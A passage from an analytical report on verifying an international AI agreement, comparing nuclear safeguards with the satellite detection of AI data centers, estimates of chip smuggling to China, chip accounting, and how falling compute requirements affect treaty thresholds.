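The attempt rate has some historical basis. Allison and Herzog count four secret programs that came to light after 1991 and drop two that began earlier, which gives about 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out any programs that nobody found. One of their sensitivity tests also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their own equation gives a reduction of about 6 percent.

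The model's assumption that detection can only improve is the one that fits Iran worst. Detection there fell sharply in 2021, 2022 and 2025 because of political decisions and bombing. If losing inspectors lowered the initial detection score from 50 to 20, the model would give about 0.43 undetected attempts in a decade even with limited AI, slightly more than it gives for transformative AI with inspectors still at work.

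## Memphis and Ajman: AI data centers seen from above

A large AI data center is harder to disguise than a centrifuge plant because it draws much more power. It needs electrical equipment to bring the power in and cooling equipment to remove the heat, and satellites can usually photograph both.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and a site that Khazna, a data center company, has been building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The professional imagery analyst who examined both sites had also labeled images for Epoch AI's data center database, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's work.

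### Recognizing a data center

Most of the useful features are recognizable in images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer.

| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, often with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and metal frames | It may be indoors, or may supply a neighbor |
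| Gas turbines | Large units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | They resemble shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | Some sites do not use them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | The fans are clear only in images finer than 30 cm |

The analyst doubts that images alone would be enough to find a large data center in an unknown location, because the buildings are too generic. Knowing the rough location helps a great deal. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana. Satellite images had helped in a similar way at Natanz in 2002, after Iranian exiles named the place.

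### Ajman: announcements ahead of construction

On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. An image taken the day before by Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose pictures are free, supports this. Although each pixel covered 10 meters, the image showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside. A sharper image from May had already shown fenced construction yards there.

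Khazna's next claim fits the images less well. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part. Foundation work was still visible in images from late May and June, and the metal frame was only nearing completion on 22 August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

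Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after breaking ground, though data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation. By April 2025 the company gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase. Anyone who relied on the first announcement would have thought the Emirates had 100 MW of AI capacity when the main building was still a frame.

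### Memphis: substations and turbines

Colossus was already running, so the analyst used it to see what can be learned from the equipment at a working site. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published a labeled image in July 2024, giving 8 MW for one substation and 150 MW for another that it planned to build. The third looks about as large as the second, which suggests another 150 MW. That matches the utility's statement in May 2025 that it was building a substation to supply 150 MW more. The estimate depended on having a similar substation of known capacity on the same site.

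According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from spring 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site, though the company had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the October satellite image shows 12.

Analysts who count equipment at one site can miss equipment elsewhere. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI started powering its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, with turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

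### From cooling fans to power

Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Counting and measuring them with Epoch AI's method gives an estimate of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site's power. The published figure is 300 MW for 200,000 AI chips, the number listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

The method rests on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. More fans and wider fans remove more heat, so an analyst who measures them can estimate how much heat each unit removes. Two formulas then give the site's power:

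power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = power for computers × facility overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the fans also have to remove. The facility overhead adds the electricity that cooling uses, along with other losses. Epoch AI normally sets the facility overhead at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for others.

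At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The method gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, while the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, an illustrative figure, the computers would use about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

Zhang's estimate for the Jiuquan reactor in China also started from cooling towers, but it gave an almost tenfold range. Epoch AI can be more precise because manufacturers publish specifications for the kinds of equipment it counts. It still cannot see how hard the owner is running that equipment, and it warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate.

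The errors Epoch AI has found so far are smaller. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had a less direct reference figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But the errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the method using the same reference data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be.

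Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on sources such as company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

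### From power to computing capacity

To convert power into computing capacity, an analyst needs to know which chips are inside:

number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.74. If the Omaha building held chips rated at 1 kW each, it would have room for about 110,000 of them. But images do not show the chips, and companies seldom say exactly what they have installed. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the site's owner and the chips that company had recently acquired.

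The type matters a great deal, as estimates from Epoch AI for four sites show. The last column divides computing capacity by power.

| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Huawei, Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

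Of the four sites, New Carlisle uses the most power but ranks third in computing capacity. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power to Huawei's site would overestimate that site's capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing capacity, had raised this kind of objection in late 2024. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from them. The Federation's analyst replied that images cannot show chips but can confirm visible equipment and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity.

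Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power from overhead images, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Their doubts about chips still stand, because the chip type comes from sales and ownership data, and the estimated number of chips depends on the type.

### A press report that reversed the coverage figure

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced the database with 13 large American sites. According to Epoch AI, these held "about 2.5 million (~15%) of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents" delivered to customers in the past several years. 404 Media reported the figure correctly. TechSpot, which drew on that article, wrongly described the 15 percent covered by the database as a "hidden subset" so obscure that no news reports or databases mentioned it.

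The database was missing about 85 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. Epoch AI had started with a few of the largest American sites and had not yet examined most others, so the gap does not show that owners were hiding capacity. An earlier dataset, which Pilz and colleagues compiled from public sources, also covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity.

Epoch AI's coverage has since risen to 46 percent, mainly because its researchers have examined more sites. The database still mainly covers large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a significant share of AI computing capacity.

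### Heat from orbit and records from the grid

Counting fans gives the power a site could use, while thermal images can help show whether it is running. In January 2026 the London company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. About 800 of its pixels would fit inside one pixel of a Landsat thermal image. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that heat is visible at the chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and that SatVu says the pattern shows which parts of the site are active.

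The company did not name the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a cryptocurrency mine that uses about 700 MW. According to Payload, a space industry publication, thermal images could be sold to investors who want to know when a data center comes online, perhaps before its owner announces it. The camera on the satellite that took the image later failed, but SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution on 30 March 2026.

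An analyst could not use heat to tell the Rockdale mine from an AI data center of the same size. Both contain rows of computers running at high power, and both need chillers and transformers.

Electricity records can help identify a data center because it draws a nearly steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, recommends monitoring power use partly because governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence. It also says that transmission lines to such large users are visible from above, and that it is unlikely any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines. Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya got its power that way, so the absence of visible lines would not rule out a secret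 site.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory list many other steady users of electricity, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals, which can all draw 10 MW around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse, and misses sites that generate their own power.

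### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the sites researchers have studied closely are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, found only three Chinese sites among the 86 then listed, and attributed the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. By contrast, Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. That count includes projects that developers had only announced, so it does not show how many data centers were running.

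The fullest public account of a single Chinese site is Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which uses satellite images to examine Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye think they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Two buildings in the southern zone and two in the western zone have dense cooling equipment, enough to cool an estimated 286 MW of computers.

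Cottier and Bye looked for small signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts". A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites the same effect, along with parked cars, as evidence that two buildings at an American site are operating.

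Cottier and Bye conclude that three of the four Horinger buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power for computers in operation at 170 MW. Cottier and Bye calculate that the site has about 113,000 chips, using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assuming four months between sale and use. These chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

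The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but the range is narrow enough for some comparisons. For example, Horinger has between 3 and 13 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, an American site that is the largest known AI data center.

It is harder to tell whether Horinger is among China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. They could have missed a large site outside those hubs. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, which removes one of the usual clues.

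### Where detection by size breaks down

All these sites are large. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the evidence weakens for smaller data centers, assuming nobody is trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
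| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container and has no distinctive features from above.

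Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

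Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study cannot establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones, but deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

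The data centers that matter may also need less power over time. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses a factor of 1.6 a year for chips. At those rates, computing capacity that needs 10 MW today would need only 2.4 to 4.2 MW in three years, which is in or below the range where Clymer's results are not reassuring.

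### The cost of false alarms

A detector also has to leave ordinary sites alone. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, most of which do no significant AI work. Suppose a program wrongly flags just 1 percent of them:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms

30,000 × 0.01 = 300 false alarms

If the data centers included five secret AI sites and the program found all five, they would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the flagged sites. Investigators would also have to check at least 100 data centers that were not secret AI sites, some on military bases or in government offices where inspectors would be unwelcome.

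False alarms are much easier to manage for large sites. A 2023 estimate, which is probably too low, puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. The same error rate would falsely flag only 3 to 13 of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. If each method wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers and the errors were independent, both methods would flag only one to three of the same ones. In practice the errors would overlap, because an ordinary data center with heavy cooling also draws a large, steady load and would look suspicious in both the images and the electricity records.

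A state could also spread the chips of one large data center over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, and think a state could probably hide a site of that size. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could train a model across separate sites at a price it would accept, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory as well as looking for buildings.

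## Smuggled chips and the search for an AI counterpart to fissile material

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still move large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. If chips are to AI what uranium is to a bomb, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest, smugglers have diverted a large amount of the material.

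### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal trade and the other from evidence of chips on sale in China.

For the first, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that capacity. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent much of it on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. The other ten cases, including one concerning a college student with six chips, are far smaller.

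Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Other shipments presumably escaped notice altogether. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI adjusts for the reliability of the larger cases separately. The simpler assumption that half of the alleged chips arrived gives results close to its own:

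| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,410,000 |
| 25 percent | 564,000 |
| 80 percent | 176,000 |

Epoch AI's own median estimate from this evidence is about 530,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It also reasons that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler learn about earlier shipments. However, smuggling may not resemble tax evasion. The report also gives two different upper limits for the detection rate, 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a note.

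The second estimate counts dealers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can interview them. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that around 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. With 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, the total would be:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

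Epoch AI's final figure for that year is 169,000. Over the two years, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two medians are fairly close, but they partly reflect the same events. For example, a Financial Times report on $1 billion of sales inside China may cover some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the range. If both estimates are off in the same direction, the real uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

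Forecasts made before the trade grew were mostly too low. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would enter China in 2023. It expected thousands to tens of thousands a year if China made a determined effort, although its simulations allowed for hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

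### Fifty thousand missing chips

The Megaspeed case resembles the accounting that the IAEA does for nuclear material. Inspectors draw up a balance for each plant:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Megaspeed started in 2023 with no chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 from Nvidia, and Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at its sites. If Megaspeed had shipped none onward, the balance would be:

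0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

The unverified chips are 37 percent of what Megaspeed imported. For Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium in June 2025, the unverified share was less than 2 percent. But a gap in the chip balance does not show where the chips went. They could be in storage or in a data center that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

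On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on a no-sell list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government took another 17 months to put the company on its trade blacklist, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

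Huang told the senators that the diversion happens after Nvidia sells its chips to computer manufacturers, whose customers Nvidia does not know. He said Nvidia had developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also quotes a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

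A few days before the hearing, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. The reporters found serial numbers for a 72-chip system in Chinese documents. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), the manufacturer, Gigabyte, matched them to a server it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 and said it did not know how the machine had reached China. Reuters had separately found central bank records in which companies pledged up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it registered at the same site, as security for loans.

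Serial numbers provided much firmer evidence than Epoch AI's model could, but for only 72 chips. Investigators would need almost 700 such matches to account for 50,000 chips. Paper records provided the lead, as rail documents did in the 1940s when the CIA was following calcium shipments to a Soviet uranium plant.

Other governments are now checking their own records. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs to find out whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common number, the total would be about 7,300, roughly a week and a half of smuggling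 at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025.

### Who owns the world's chips

A nuclear inspector starts from a declared stock of nuclear material. For AI chips, the nearest public counterpart is Epoch AI's ownership data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate how much capacity someone could hide. They describe the totals as numbers of chips, but the figures must be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25 percent of the world total.

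| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies identified by name | 15.7 million | 78 percent |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 million | 6 percent |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17 percent |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Nobody has counted these chips, so Epoch AI estimates how they are distributed. It starts with Nvidia's sales and Nvidia's statements that four or five large customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks whether the results fit their reported spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 percent because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia hardware while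 expanding its AI work. This is a sensible way to compare large companies, but it cannot show that a particular chip is where its owner says it is.

The IAEA, by contrast, weighs and samples the material. It expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant and 1 percent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. Even these small percentages can amount to a worrying quantity of material at a large site. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

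Epoch AI assumes that smugglers did not get their chips from the largest owners, so most smuggled chips probably belong under "everyone else" in the table. The median estimate of 660,000 would be a fifth of that group, and the upper estimate of 1.6 million would be almost half. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. It is about the size of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, so the accounts alone cannot rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

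### The case that chips are a chokepoint

Records of chips are poor partly because governments have not tried to keep better ones. Chips come from a very narrow supply chain, so governments could count them at the source.

| Step | What it does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Prints the smallest circuit patterns onto silicon | ASML alone makes the machines |
| Fabrication | Builds the processors | TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones |
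| High-bandwidth memory | Supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joins the processor and memory in one unit | TSMC dominates |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, or stop production if necessary. They think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. In this respect, chips look easier to control than fissile material, because Iran and North Korea built enrichment plants in secret, and Iraq was building one with a method from the 1940s.

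*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason to track chips as well as buildings: chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate.

Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can check a random sample. CNAS calculated how many checks would be needed to notice a large loss from a list of exported chips:

number of checks = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ total chips)

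If 10,000 chips were missing out of 1 million, 229 random checks would give a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of them. If 10,000 were missing out of 20 million, it would take about 4,600 checks, which would still cost little compared with the chips. But sampling requires a complete list of chips, and CNAS noted in 2023 that the US government had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be.

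A hidden stock of chips also loses value much faster than a stock of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of heavily used data center chips fail each year. At that rate, 60 percent would still work after ten years, but they would be far slower than new ones. Someone with a secret data center would therefore need new chips to keep up with rivals, and each delivery would risk discovery.

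The chokepoint is weaker for a country that can make its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. One reason was that Nvidia's legal exports to China had stopped. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, as the Horinger site shows, but a government willing to pay for the power could use them. Export controls have slowed China's access to the best chips, but they have given it a strong reason to develop a supply chain that foreign governments cannot monitor.

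### Ordinary goods with many owners and users

States have few peaceful uses for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so an unexplained kilogram of either is alarming in itself. Companies buy AI chips by the million for search engines, advertising and cloud services. An unexplained shipment of chips may be a customs violation, a delivery to a small cloud company or a clerical mistake.

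Chips also give off nothing that identifies them in transit. Radiation detectors at a port can pick up poorly shielded plutonium, but a crate of AI servers looks like any other crate of electronics. Malaysian customs officers once found $12 million of AI chips in 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. A large smuggling operation can still leave commercial evidence. According to the Supermicro indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Anyone comparing its orders with its premises could have noticed the mismatch.

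Even perfect records of ownership would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. Chinese companies can rent too. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US rules generally allowed such rentals as of April 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals, so it understates how much restricted computing power Chinese developers can use.

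A uranium stockpile has no equivalent to this, since nobody can build a bomb from uranium that stays in another country.

### Copying the weights

Fissile material is hard to make and cannot be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, a careful inventory will reveal the loss. An inventory would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

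The file is also small. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, as could two ordinary eight-chip servers. One of the treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, presumably because so few chips can do so much.

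The ease of copying a trained model weakens the comparison between chips and fissile material more than smuggling does. Every additional bomb needs more plutonium, whereas a developer needs a large cluster only once to train a model, and anyone with the model's weights can then run it on a few servers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data center, but no accounting method could confirm afterwards that nobody had copied them.

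### How many chips a model needs

The IAEA defines a significant quantity in kilograms. An AI equivalent would have to combine the number of chips with the time they run:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. (The H100-equivalent is based on simpler 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast.) Real training runs lose time to moving data and to failures, so suppose they use 40 percent of that speed. For 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips:

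10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect 10,000 H100-equivalents to be roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognize. A developer willing to wait that long could, in principle, train a model of this size at a site near the limit of detection.

Models of this size are still current. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that some of these advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train them. So an observer who assumed that only a much larger cluster could train a leading model would have been looking for the wrong kind of site.

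Four proposals for international agreements set a strict ceiling on the compute used in one training run, and their ceilings differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The next table shows what a violator would need to perform different amounts of computation in 30 days.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 30 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
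| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 100 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 960,000 | 1,000 MW |

At the top of the range, inspectors would be looking for one of the largest data centers in the world, and at the bottom, for a site that uses about as much power as a large supermarket or a small hospital. By comparison, the plutonium figures that the IAEA and the US Department of Energy use differ by only a factor of two.

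### Spreading the work across sites

The chips can be spread across several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites as small as the 5,000-chip ones that Scher and Thiergart describe.

Distance slows training because the chips must keep combining their results. In the usual method, each chip processes part of the data, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, one exchange would be 2 terabytes and take 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the computation in each step took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle 94 percent of the time.

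Developers can avoid most of this delay by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before merging the changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips in this example would wait about 3 percent of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

The method has worked on a modest scale. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on about a trillion tokens (pieces of text), using machines spread over three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The participants used connections they did not control, and a government with its own fiber-optic cables between sites could do better.

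Commercial pressure may also improve distributed training. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW of power by 2030 if recent growth continued, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect that companies may divide training runs among several locations to avoid needing that much power at one site. An agreement that relied on distributed training remaining difficult would be risky, because companies have a strong reason to make it easier.

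Spreading out production has helped nuclear proliferators less than it could help AI developers. A state can enrich uranium at several small plants, but it has to move the uranium between them and gather enough in one place for a bomb. Sites that train a model together only need to exchange data, which can travel through encrypted connections like any other traffic.

### A quantity that keeps shrinking

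Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing, by improving the model's design, choosing better training data and changing the training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. In December 2026, Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms.

If sixfold improvement continued, the requirements for matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall quickly:

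| Years from now | Training compute | H100s needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,700 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 450 |

The number of chips would drop below 10,000 after about 15 months. A treaty that began with a limit suited to satellite monitoring would soon have to lower it to a level where satellites cannot tell an AI site from a supermarket.

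Such estimates are uncertain, and sixfold is an average from a period of exceptional investment. Some improvements may work well only in very large models, so someone with a few hundred chips might not benefit from them. A developer who had to rediscover the new methods would also progress more slowly than the table suggests, although companies and universities publish many of their ideas.

The significant quantity for plutonium does not shrink in this way, and the IAEA has kept it at 8 kg for decades. Weapon designers have learned to use less plutonium than the first bombs did, but a chain reaction still needs enough material to capture the neutrons it produces. If plutonium requirements had fallen sixfold a year, 8 kg would have become 37 grams after three years, and inspectors could not have kept track of it.

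### Research and large-scale use

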